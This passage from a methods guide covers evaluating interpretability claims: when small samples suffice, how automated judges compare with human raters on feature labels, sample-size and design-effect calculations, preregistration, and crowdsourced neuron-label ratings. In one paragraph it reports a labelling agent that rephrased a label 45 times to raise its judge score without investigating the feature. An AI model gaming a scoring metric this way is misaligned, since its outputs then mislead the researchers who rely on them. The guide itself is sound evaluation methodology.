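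The main objection to all this is the amount of computation it takes. One hundred searches take one hundred times the computation of one, which is manageable with fast approximations in a small model but perhaps not with exact effects in a large one. Researchers who can run only ten repetitions should still report them. Ten circuits are enough to see that half of the connections change from sample to sample, but too few to estimate how often a particular connection appears.

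### When a small sample is enough

One confirmed counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. For example, if a neuron is labelled as responding only to song titles, a single dataset in which it responds to something else shows that the label is too narrow. The researcher should repeat the measurement and rule out coding errors to make sure the counterexample is real, but more counterexamples would add nothing to the refutation.

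A careful study of one model can also establish that something is possible, for example that a neural network can learn a particular algorithm. Researchers may choose the model for such a study because it is likely to contain the algorithm, but choosing models this way would bias an estimate of how common the algorithm is.

A few observations are enough to detect a large effect. Suppose ablating a component changes the model's answer on 10 of 10 independent prompts, while ablating a random component of the same kind changes it on 0 of 10 others. If the two ablations had the same effect, the chance of a split this extreme in either direction would be about 1 in 92,000. There is therefore little doubt that the effect exists, although its exact size is uncertain and the true rate of changed answers could be as low as 74%.

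This reasoning assumes that the researchers chose the component before they saw the ten results. If they had instead searched 16,000 features for one that is active on exactly the right five of the ten prompts, about 16 would match by chance even if every feature switched on and off at random (16,000 / 2¹⁰). A perfect match on ten prompts is therefore almost no evidence for a feature found by this search, although it would be strong evidence for one chosen in advance. Ten new prompts would be enough to check the matching features, because each one that had matched by chance would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching again.

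## When human judgement is needed and what automated judges can replace

The invented paper calls its circuit "human-understandable", but the only people who judged anything in it were its two authors. Whether a paper needs other people's judgement depends on what it claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Ablating this component changes which verb the model prefers | An ablation, with no participants |
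| People can understand this feature label | People who didn't write the label use it to predict when the feature is active |
| This explanation helps doctors find tumours | Those doctors look for tumours with and without it |

A claim about "people" also has to specify which people. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation may be clear to interpretability researchers but not to experts in the field where the model is used, or vice versa.

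Authors can define "interpretable" by how well a model performs, then use the word to make a claim about people. In an invented paper on feature labels, a feature counts as interpretable if a language model can use its label to predict when the feature is active, with at least 80% accuracy. The results section reports that 75% of features are interpretable, which is correct by that definition. The features are then described as understandable to humans in the discussion and recommended to hospitals in the conclusion. The only evidence for this is the language model's predictions, and no people were tested.

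An author can catch this by replacing every "interpretable" with what the study measured. "A language model can predict the activity of 75% of features from their labels" still summarises the results fairly, but it no longer supports the sentence about humans.

### How many papers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of papers and preprints. They found 18,254 whose title or abstract used terms such as "explainable AI". Of these, 253 also used a term for testing with people, such as "user evaluation". The researchers reviewed those 253, set aside 16 as off topic and found some form of human evaluation in 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

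The search could easily have missed human studies. It covered only titles and abstracts, and it matched "human" or "user" only just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The printed list does not include "study", so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" would not match. Neither would one that describes asking 30 radiologists. Suh and colleagues counted all 18,001 papers outside the subset as having no human evaluation, without reviewing them.

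Other surveys suggest that the true share of papers with user studies is much higher than Suh and colleagues found. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies, almost five times as many as Suh and colleagues found. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%, but two surveys of narrower sets of papers found higher shares. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) found user studies in about 20% of papers from 2014 to 2020. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) found them in 11% of 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences, while 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

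The 11% is also uncertain because a language model read the papers and answered 20 questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them (88%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 96%). That is about one check per question, so the question on user studies was barely tested. If the model wrongly reported a user study in 12% of papers without one, those errors alone could produce a figure of about 11%.

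The denominator of the 0.7% is a separate problem, because a paper can use the term "interpretable machine learning" without claiming that anyone will understand the result. Suh and colleagues wanted to know how many of the papers that claim human explainability test the claim. They acknowledge that papers on scientific discovery, or on how a system works, may not need broad human testing, and they suppose that such papers are a small minority, but they did not count them. The figure of 128 out of the 237 on-topic papers (54%) doesn't answer their question either, because the search selected those papers for mentioning tests with people.

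A better estimate would come from a random sample of the 18,254 papers. Suppose researchers read 200 of them, decide that 100 make a claim about people, and find a human evaluation in 15 of those 100. The share would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 23%. Until someone does this, it's safer to cite the 0.7% as the share that a narrow search found. Even so, all three surveys found that human studies are in the minority.

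Some of the evidence is weak even in the 128 papers. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable or had them compare it with an obviously worse one, which mostly measures plausibility. Of the 109 papers without a human evaluation, some claimed to be explainable by design, and others treated an explanation as intuitive because it was short or in plain language. Suh and colleagues point out that short texts can also confuse readers.

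### Whether every explanation needs people

Pičulin and colleagues argue that user studies are key to understanding the value of explainable AI, because the field's end goal is to meet the needs of society. They want researchers to rely less on formulas, but they are also very critical of existing user studies. Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a drug released without clinical trials.

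Moshkovitz and colleagues also think explanations have value only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. But they mainly criticise methods presented as useful to stakeholders, and exempt research on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. This exemption depends on the researchers' claims, not their field. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders can report the effect of ablating a feature without recruiting participants. If they also claim that the features will help auditors, the criticism applies to that claim.

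One could object that science is for people too, but an ablation result is just as true if nobody can follow the circuit.

Evaluation by formula also has advantages. It costs less than a user study and is easier to repeat, because participants differ from one another and remember earlier questions. It can also avoid people's preference for plausible but unfaithful explanations, such as the heatmaps that barely changed when researchers randomised the network. In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) consider user studies indispensable for judging properties such as usability. But they say researchers adopted them so quickly, and with so little guidance, that the results are hard to compare and may not reflect real use.

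However, a formula cannot establish that an explanation helps someone make decisions. Jessica Hullman explains why in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a post about a paper she wrote with Ziyang Guo and Berk Ustun. Most explanations are computed from a case and the model's prediction for it. An ideal decision-maker who already has both, and knows how they relate to the outcome, gains nothing from the explanation. It can help only people who overlook or misuse that information, so its value depends on how they think. Measuring that value requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to work with or without the explanation.

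Hullman and her co-authors still use formulas to decide whether the experiment is worth running. In an invented example, giving every patient the same treatment is right 80% of the time, and making perfect use of each patient's data would be right 82% of the time. The data can improve accuracy by at most two percentage points, so a study that found no benefit from the explanation would be weak evidence against it.

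A more faithful explanation doesn't always lead to better understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 200 participants, using explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Participants classified time series and couldn't rely on prior knowledge or visual intuition. Some differences in correctness produced no difference in understanding.

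Moshkovitz and colleagues propose validating each formula, such as a score for sparsity or stability, against how well people perform the task. This seems the best compromise for claims about usefulness.

Researchers can also collect human judgements once and reuse them. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares features of vision models with human-annotated concepts, and checks the matches by changing specific attributes. Suh and colleagues would not count this as a human evaluation. That is reasonable, because the annotations can show that a feature corresponds to a human concept, but not that a person shown the feature would recognise the concept.

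### How automated judges score features

Human evaluation is least practical for feature labels because there are so many. At two minutes each, a person would need 50,000 hours to examine 1.5 million features. The research group EleutherAI estimated that language models could interpret that many features of GPT-2 for between $1,300 and $8,500, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Researchers therefore often use an automated judge, a language model that scores explanations in place of a person.

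Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. One language model receives texts along with a neuron's activity on each token and writes a label for the neuron. Another model receives only the label and a text, and predicts the neuron's activity on every token. The label scores higher when the predictions are closer to the real activity.

Later methods give the judge an easier task. In *detection*, the judge reads a label and a text and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in that text. In *fuzzing*, it decides whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With all of these methods, a low score could mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear pattern to describe.

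Intruder detection avoids this ambiguity by leaving out the label. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) show the judge five short texts. Four activate the feature to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. They highlight the active tokens in those four and random tokens in the intruder, so that it doesn't stand out. A judge who consistently finds the intruder must have noticed something that the other four share. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

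Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features from four layers of a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They answered 10 to 20 prompts per feature, or between 1,050 and 2,100 judgements in total. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time among the texts that activated the feature most strongly. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

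They then gave the task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, with 50 prompts per feature. The rank correlation between its scores and theirs was 0.83, where 1 would mean that both put the features in exactly the same order. With 105 features, the 95% interval is roughly 0.76 to 0.88. A further comparison on 105 features used the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and included other automated scores:

| Automated score | Correlation with human intruder scores |
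|---|---|
| Example embedding | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to turn texts into vectors, then checks whether the texts that activate a feature lie close together. It did as well as the language models with much less compute, but only after Paulo and Belrose trained the small model for this task. The low figure for detection is a reason for caution about papers that use it alone, although detection also depends on the label and so measures something slightly different. The choice of judge matters too, since Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker language model, had a correlation of only 0.52 with the human scores.

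The human scores are imprecise. At an accuracy of 64%, a feature's score has a standard error of 15 percentage points with 10 prompts and 11 with 20. This noise lowers the measured correlation between the judge's scores and people's, so the true correlation may be higher than 0.83. On 40 features with three to five prompts each, two people's scores had a correlation of 0.87. Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's.

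The main weakness is that the human judges designed the test and know sparse autoencoders well. Their results are good evidence that a strong language model can stand in for interpretability researchers on this task, but weaker evidence that it can stand in for people in general.

### When experts score below the machine

In a 2026 report, Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels from three sources for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. The first source was Delphi, EleutherAI's software for labelling features automatically. The second was an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses and change a feature's activity. The third was a group of human experts who used similar tools on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the labels.

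| Source of labels | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The report's summary gives the result as 58% for the experts against 82% and 84%, but the 58% is a detection score and the other two figures are averages. The like-for-like gap is still large, at 14 to 16 points, and the experts had the best label for only one of the 27 features.

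Some individual results suggest that the score is at fault. For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature, but it scored 59%. Another feature predicts that the next word will relate to applications. The experts' label described this effect and scored 55%, while Delphi's described patterns in the input and scored 85.5%. Detection only tests which texts activate a feature, so correctly describing the feature's effect on the output does not raise the score.

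The scores also did not reflect faults that the researchers could see. Delphi had the highest average score, but when Parkhamchuk and Payne examined its labels for 50 features, they found that 19 failed their criteria, for example because they were too broad, factually wrong or too long to be useful.

The experts' labels may still be partly at fault. Parkhamchuk and Payne set the criteria by which these labels were better, and they report no test in which outsiders used them. One expert label scored 30.5% on detection, well below the 50% expected from guessing, although it had seemed accurate in manual tests. The judge may have misread it, but a person might have too. A label with so many qualifications that readers can't apply it is faulty, even if every qualification is true.

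Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features themselves may limit how well any label can score, and call their result weak evidence for this. But a simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so those two had not reached the limit. *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, another paper on labelling agents, hypothesises instead that some features may seem impossible to interpret because most studies ask for an explanation in one attempt, with no chance to test and refine it.

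The automated score seems more likely to be wrong than the experts, but only a test with people can settle the question. Researchers could give both sets of labels to readers who wrote neither and see which set helps them better predict which texts activate a feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which three annotators each read labels for 50 features and, for each feature, chose which of two texts with similar meanings activated it. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct out of 50 (87%), compared with 50% for guessing. If readers did better with the experts' labels, that would show that the automated score ranks the less useful labels higher.

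### Validating an automated judge

Researchers who want to use a judge on thousands of features can first compare it with people on a small subset:

1. Write down the task and the pass mark. For example, a label passes if someone who reads it picks the activating text in at least 9 of 10 pairs, which would happen by guessing about 1% of the time.
2. Draw features at random from the full set that the judge will score. Leave out any that helped to develop the judge's instructions.
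3. Give the task to at least two people from the audience named in the claim, who did not write the labels and who work independently.
4. Check how often these people agree with each other. If they often disagree, the task is too unclear to validate any judge.
5. Fix the judge's model version and instructions, and give it exactly the same items.
6. Count the judge's errors separately for labels that passed and labels that failed with people.
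7. Use these error rates to correct the judge's result for the full set.

Suppose the two invented researchers do this for 100 of their 16,000 features, and count a label as passing only if both readers reach the pass mark. The invented results are:

| | Passed with people | Failed with people |
|---|---|---|
| Passed by the judge | 63 | 15 |
| Failed by the judge | 7 | 15 |

The judge agrees with people on 78 of the 100 labels. This is only slightly better than a judge that passed every label, which would agree on 70. It passes 90% of the good labels (63 of 70) but also half of the bad ones (15 of 30).

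The judge then passes 80% of all 16,000 labels. Since it passes too many bad ones, the researchers should correct this figure:

true share = (share passed by the judge − false-pass rate) / (correct-pass rate − false-pass rate) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 75%

The false-pass rate comes from only 30 labels, so its 95% interval is 33% to 67%. Across that range, the true share could be from 57% to 82%, before allowing for error in the other rate. The estimate is therefore imprecise even though all 16,000 features were scored, and improving it requires people to check more labels.

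Even close agreement on the subset doesn't show that the features matter to the model. Heap and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high scores do not guarantee that a sparse autoencoder has recovered anything the model learned. People might well give a random network's features high scores too, just as annotators found clear patterns in random directions of BERT's activity. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using a random network as a baseline.

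A feature with a high interpretability score may not be useful for controlling the model either. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang et al., 2026) compared features' interpretability scores with how well changing their activity steered the model's output. Among the features most effective for steering, the correlation was about zero and sometimes negative.

An automated judge's agreement with people may also hold only for the features and people in the subset where the two were compared. Paulo and Belrose applied their automated scores to features from larger models, but compared those scores only with one another, not with human judgements. A judge that agrees with interpretability researchers may still approve labels that confuse doctors.

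Agreement can also break down once researchers start optimising for the judge's score. As Parkhamchuk and Payne revised their agent's instructions, its labels became more like Delphi's, because the judge scored that style higher. In one run, the agent rephrased a label 45 times to try to raise its score by 2%, without investigating the feature any further. People should therefore check a sample of the final labels, since a judge that scored the early ones accurately may score the final ones too highly.

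## Designing and sizing a human evaluation

Suppose the two invented researchers decide to test whether people can understand their agreement circuit. They have to choose a question, participants, a task, a comparison, an outcome, a sample size and an analysis, roughly in that order, because each choice depends on the earlier ones.

Whether people can understand the circuit is too vague a question to test, but researchers can test whether people who have read a one-page description of it predict the model's choice of verb more accurately than people who haven't. This question specifies a group, a task and an outcome, and a negative answer would count against the claim that people can understand the circuit.

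### Participants and task

Participants should come from the group the claim is about, such as engineers if the description is meant for debugging models. If the claim is that anyone can follow the description, researchers can recruit lay people online, but they should ask about technical background, because people who know AI or programming often respond differently to explanations. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 220 papers with user studies, published between 2012 and July 2022. Of the 152 that tested only lay users, 107 showed no sign that the researchers had asked about technical background. In 84 of those 107, the researchers still drew conclusions about people in general.

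Anyone who speaks English knows which verb is correct, so a participant can ignore the description and answer by grammar. If the model picks the correct verb on 95% of prompts, that participant will predict the model 95% of the time, and the description could add at most five percentage points. The researchers could instead take half of the prompts from cases where the model makes a mistake. Answering by grammar would then score 50%, and only someone with some idea of when the model fails could do much better. But the scores would no longer show how well people would predict the model on ordinary text.

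They should also leave out any prompt that the description uses as an example, since participants could answer it from memory.

### What to compare the explanation with

Participants' 70% score with the description means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with a group that does the same task without an explanation, and participants should be randomly assigned to the groups. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lacked reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Most also poorly represented real users and applications.

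A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no information about how the model works. It might be a heatmap with random colours, or a page about a made-up circuit that matches the real page in length, layout and confident tone. People may do better with any explanation because they spend longer on the task or take it more seriously, and a placebo group shows how much of the improvement comes from that. If participants scored 60% with no explanation, 64% with the placebo and 70% with the real explanation, the content of the real explanation would account for six of the ten points of improvement.

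A placebo can also mislead people, so it shouldn't be the only comparison. If people scored 60% with no description, 52% with the placebo and 60% with the real description, the real description would beat the placebo by eight points even though it hadn't improved their scores.

Researchers who claim that their method is better than another need a group that uses the other method, with the same presentation and time limit. For example, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) ran three large experiments that compared individual neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders and similar methods produce. But a comparison between two methods can't show that either is useful. In AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), a research group describes two projects with domain experts, one on fraud in online shopping and one on matching papers with peer reviewers, in which popular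 explanation methods did not improve people's performance. For the matching task, the group then developed a method that highlights similar passages in a submitted paper and a reviewer's profile. AIhub reports that people did better with these highlights than with a standard model explanation or with no explanation, and the comparison with no explanation is what justifies using the highlights.

### Measuring performance before preference

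The main outcome should be how well participants do the task. Researchers can also ask whether they liked the explanation or felt they understood it, but these answers mostly measure plausibility. These questions should come after the task, because participants who have just called an explanation clear may feel they have to act as if it were.

An overall accuracy can hide harm when people use a model's advice to make decisions. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. In an invented experiment, people without explanations decide correctly in 85% of the cases where the model is right and 50% of the cases where it is wrong. People with explanations decide correctly in 95% and 30%:

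- without explanations: 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%
- with explanations: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%

Accuracy rises by four points, but people catch fewer of the model's mistakes. This could happen if the explanations simply made people more willing to agree with the model. If the explanations are meant for oversight, the share of mistakes caught (30%) matters more than overall accuracy (82%), so researchers should report accuracy separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

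### Calculating the sample size

To compare the accuracy of two groups, p₁ and p₂, with 80% power and a significance level of 0.05, the number of independent judgements per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 60% and 70%, this is 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| Accuracy in the two groups | Independent judgements per group |
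|---|---|
| 60% and 80% | 80 |
| 60% and 70% | 350 |
| 64% and 70% | 960 |
| 60% and 65% | 1,470 |

The third row shows the invented comparison with a placebo. A study large enough to compare the description with no description may therefore be much too small to compare it with a placebo.

The difference in the formula should be the smallest one that would matter, which is a judgement about how the explanation will be used. An author who enters the difference they hope for will get a small sample and will probably miss a smaller difference that would still matter.

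With only 50 judgements per group, researchers would detect a true difference between 60% and 70% less than one time in five. An observed difference would have to be at least about 19 points to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true ten-point difference, making it look nearly twice as large or more.

### Several judgements from one person

The 350 judgements have to be independent, so they can't all come from the same person. Someone who misreads the description will get many prompts wrong for the same reason, and a linguist will get many right. If the researchers asked one person all 350 questions, they would learn very little about how other people would do.

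The researchers can correct for this with the design effect, as they did for templates. They multiply the 350 by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is now the number of judgements per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With a ρ of 0.1:

| Judgements per person | People per group | Total judgements per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 353 | 353 |
| 5 | 99 | 495 |
| 20 | 52 | 1,040 |
| 100 | 39 | 3,900 |

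Asking each person 20 questions instead of one reduces the number of people needed per group from 353 to 52, which is worthwhile because recruiting people and having them read the description takes time. Going from 20 questions to 100 reduces the number by only 13 more and would probably bore participants. With a ρ of 0.1, each group needs at least 36 people, however many questions each person answers. Two readers who answered 175 questions each would supply 350 judgements, but these would provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones.

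The researchers need to choose the prompts just as carefully. Instead of showing all 52 people the same 20 prompts, they can draw a different set for each person from a large pool.

Another way to reduce the number of participants needed is to test everyone twice, before and after they read the description. This removes stable differences between people from the comparison, but participants may improve through practice. A second group that reads the placebo between tests would show how much people improve without the real description.

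The invented study has three groups of 52, or 156 people. Paying each of them $12 an hour for 15 minutes would cost $468, plus fees. Engineers would cost far more, and finding 156 of them might be impossible. In that case the researchers can drop a group, test everyone twice or accept that they can detect only a larger difference.

### How published studies choose their samples

Few authors explain their sample size. Peters and Carman accepted four kinds of reason: a power calculation, a rule of thumb or comparison with earlier studies, practical limits such as money, and, for interviews, reaching the point where more participants add nothing new. Of the 220 papers, 194 (88.2%) gave no reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power calculation. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies gave a reason.

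Papers that gave a reason for their sample size tended to have larger samples, although the correlation was weak (0.18, p = 0.009). Careful or well-funded teams may both justify their sample size and recruit more people, so the correlation doesn't show that writing a justification leads to larger samples.

Peters and Carman also classified the conclusions and found that 150 papers (68.2%) made at least one claim about users, people or humans in general. Of those, 127 (84.7%) gave no reason for the sample size. The counts imply that reasons were even rarer in the more cautious papers, since only 3 of the other 70 gave one, compared with 23 of the 150. The 84.7% is therefore poor evidence that authors who generalise are especially careless.

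The 68.2% also depends on a strict rule. One broad sentence was enough to classify a paper as unrestricted, even if the paper qualified its claims elsewhere, and the present tense could make a sentence count as broad. For example, "Users prefer diverse explanations" would be unrestricted, but "users preferred diverse explanations" would not. Some authors may have used the present tense out of habit, without meaning to describe all people, but someone reading only the abstract couldn't tell.

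A larger sample might make a broader claim reasonable, but only if it includes more than one kind of person. Among the quantitative studies, papers with unrestricted claims had somewhat larger samples, but the difference was not significant (correlation 0.17, 95% interval −0.01 to 0.34, p = 0.061). When Peters and Carman left out papers without peer review, the correlation was 0.21 and the difference became significant (p = 0.027). They summarise the main result as no evidence of a link, but the two results together look more like a weak link, much too weak to justify most of the broad claims.

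### How many preference judgements are enough

If the claim is that people prefer one explanation to another, the researchers do need preference judgements. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, works out the numbers for people who compare two AI models' answers and pick the better one. Suppose people choose model B at a rate of 50% plus a margin δ. To detect the preference with 90% power at a significance level of 0.05, the number of judgements is:

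n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

A true preference of 70% takes about 66 judgements, 60% takes 263, and 55% takes about 1,050.

Lee then looked at real preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots using their own prompts. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 judgements, six had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among these six was 0.072, which takes about 500 judgements to detect. In other data, 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between code generators had margins this small.

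The Arena data don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that most comparisons have small margins. The median margin across the 34 pairs was 0.32, which takes only 26 judgements to detect. Lee attributes the large margins to selection, because pairs with a clear winner attracted more judgements. So the data show that some comparisons have small margins and need many judgements, but not how common these comparisons are.

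Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin before planning the full study. In the worked example, people prefer model B in 56% of 50 judgements, so the margin is 0.06 and the full study needs about 731 judgements. But the 95% confidence interval for that 56% is 42% to 69%. If the true rate were 69%, about 75 judgements would be enough, and if it were near 50%, no feasible number would be. A pilot of this size can reveal a very large preference, but it can't establish whether the full study needs 300, 731 or 3,000 judgements. It is safer to base the sample size on the smallest margin that would matter.

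The formula applies whenever people choose between two options, including two explanations of the same output. Lee's warning that an inconclusive result is not evidence of equality also applies to explanations. Curated prompts may help too. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with a fixed set of structured prompts, preferences varied less from prompt to prompt than on Chatbot Arena, by a factor of about 1.5. Researchers comparing explanations could similarly choose cases where the two explanations differ in content, though their result would then apply only to such cases.

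Other parts apply less well to studies of explanations. The formula compares one rate with a fixed 50%. With two groups, researchers have to estimate both rates, so telling 60% from 70% at 90% power takes about 470 judgements per group, compared with 263 in total for telling 60% from 50%. Lee also discards ties, which makes the estimates a best case, and two explanations of one output could easily be too similar to choose between. Arena users rarely repeated a prompt, so the judgements were close to independent within prompts, but in many explanation studies a few people judge the same items repeatedly. None of the data concern explanations, so researchers can't use them to predict what margin to expect.

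### Fixing the analysis in advance

Researchers who choose their analysis after seeing the data can often find one that gives a significant result. If they measure five unrelated outcomes and there is no real effect on any, the chance that at least one is significant at the 0.05 level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Checking the result repeatedly as participants come in also raises the chance of a false positive. If researchers check five times at even intervals and stop at the first significant result, that chance is about 14%.

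The two invented researchers can avoid this by publishing a dated plan before they recruit anyone. It might say:

- The main comparison is between the real description and the placebo, and the outcome is the share of correct predictions.
- Each group has 52 people, and nobody analyses the results before all 156 have finished.
- The researchers exclude anyone who fails either of two attention checks, and report how many they excluded from each group.
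- They calculate one accuracy score for each person and compare the group averages, so the sample size in the test is the number of people.
- A difference of ten points or more would matter in practice. If the 95% interval includes both zero and ten, they will call the result inconclusive.

They can still explore the data afterwards, for example to see whether linguists did better, as long as they label the result as exploratory.

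### Crowdsourced ratings of feature labels

Some human evaluations use people as annotators instead of testing their understanding. To check a label for a neuron in a vision model, for example, researchers can pay online workers to say which images contain the labelled concept, then compare the answers with the neuron's activity. In earlier studies, workers usually saw only the images that activated the neuron most strongly and rated how well the label matched them.

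Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, want to replace the practice of showing workers only a neuron's top images, because it measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activating images that contain the concept. In an invented example, a neuron responds to 100 images out of 10,000, and all 100 show borzois. The label "animal" fits all of them, so its recall is 100%. But if 4,000 of the 10,000 images show animals, the label wrongly implies that the neuron responds to the other 3,900, and workers who see only the top images can't notice the error. They also can't tell whether the label fits the neuron's weaker activity.

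Oikarinen and colleagues use the correlation between the neuron's activity and the presence of the concept across all images. If the neuron in the example is either on or off, the correlation is 1 for "borzoi" and 0.12 for "animal". Measuring this directly is expensive, because workers have to check every image for the concept. For a dataset of 50,000 images, evaluating one label for one neuron costs about $600.

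Most concepts are rare, so a random sample of images, though cheaper, can miss them entirely. A sample of 180 images has an 84% chance of containing no example of a concept that occurs in one image in 1,000. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They first use SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to estimate where the concept occurs. They then choose images with a probability that rises with each image's estimated contribution to the correlation, so workers see many images that strongly activate the neuron and probably contain the concept. A fifth of the sampling is uniform, so every image can be selected.

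To undo the bias in the selection, each image gets a weight equal to its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling counts one tenth as much. Selecting and weighting images this way reduced the number needed by a factor of about 13.

The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues report in their supplement that, with 180 images, the average error in the correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly. For concepts it could barely detect, the error hardly changed (27.1% and 26.8%). The method may therefore help least with unusual features, where human judgement is most valuable.

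### When raters make mistakes

When a concept is rare, the images that raters mark by mistake can outnumber the ones they mark correctly, just as false alarms outnumbered correct alarms for the probe that looked for harmful requests. In the 2025 version of the study, *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, raters made errors on 13% of judgements. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of 10,000 images. A rater with this error rate correctly marks 87 of the 100 images that contain it, but also marks 1,287 of the 9,900 that don't. The share of positive ratings that are right is:

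87 / (87 + 1,287) = 6%

If two raters judge every image independently and the researchers count only the images that both marked, the share rises to 31%. The 2026 version used ten neurons instead of five for this check, and estimated an error rate of 23%, which makes the problem considerably worse:

| Raters who all marked the image | Right if raters err 13% of the time | Right if raters err 23% of the time |
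|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 31% | 10% |
| 3 | 75% | 27% |

Oikarinen and colleagues chose these raters for their experience and record, accepting only workers in the United States with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. The table also assumes that raters err independently. If an image is ambiguous, several raters may make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

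Importance sampling doesn't remove the problem. It shows workers the concept more often, so more of their positive ratings are right, but the weights restore the original proportions, so mistakes on ordinary images affect the result as much as they would without it.

The usual remedy is a majority vote, but this ignores how rare the concept is. Oikarinen and colleagues instead use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present. If β is the probability before any ratings, η is the error rate, and a of m raters marked the image:

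P(present) = β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ / (β(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − β)ηᵃ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵃ)

With the researchers' values of β = 0.05 and η = 0.23, an image that two of three raters marked has a 15% probability of containing the concept, although a majority vote would count the concept as present. If all three marked it, the probability is 66%. The researchers can also set β for each image to SigLIP's estimate. If SigLIP gave a probability of 60%, marks from two of three raters would raise it to 83%.

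This pooling cut the ratings needed per image by a factor of about three. Together with importance sampling, it made the evaluation about 40 times cheaper. The main study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels, with 180 images per pair and three raters per image. At 0.4 cents per rating, it cost $2,160 instead of an estimated $90,000. The 2025 version reported a 150-fold saving, so such figures depend a good deal on the validation study they are based on.

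Oikarinen and colleagues chose their sample size using a validation study in which nine raters judged every image. They resampled those ratings to find the combination of images and raters with the lowest error for their budget, which was 180 images and three raters. The best number of raters rose with the budget. The expected error in a single correlation was still 20% to 25%, which is tolerable when averaging over 100 neurons but would be too high for judging one neuron reliably.

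Among the five labelling methods in the main study, Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation for both vision models, but the strength of the evidence for its lead depends on how the ratings were pooled. When β came from SigLIP, Linear Explanations beat the runner-up for the second model by 0.245 to 0.157 (p = 0.004). When β was the same for all images, the scores were 0.102 and 0.093 (p = 0.43). This version of Linear Explanations also learns its labels from SigLIP, so using SigLIP in the evaluation may favour it. Pooling with the same β for all images is fairer here because it relies only on human ratings, and under it the top two methods are hard to separate.

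These ratings can show whether a label is accurate but not whether it helps anyone. Oikarinen and colleagues also warn that non-expert raters may favour simple labels over ones that need specialist knowledge, in which case researchers may have to recruit experts.

### What a small study can offer

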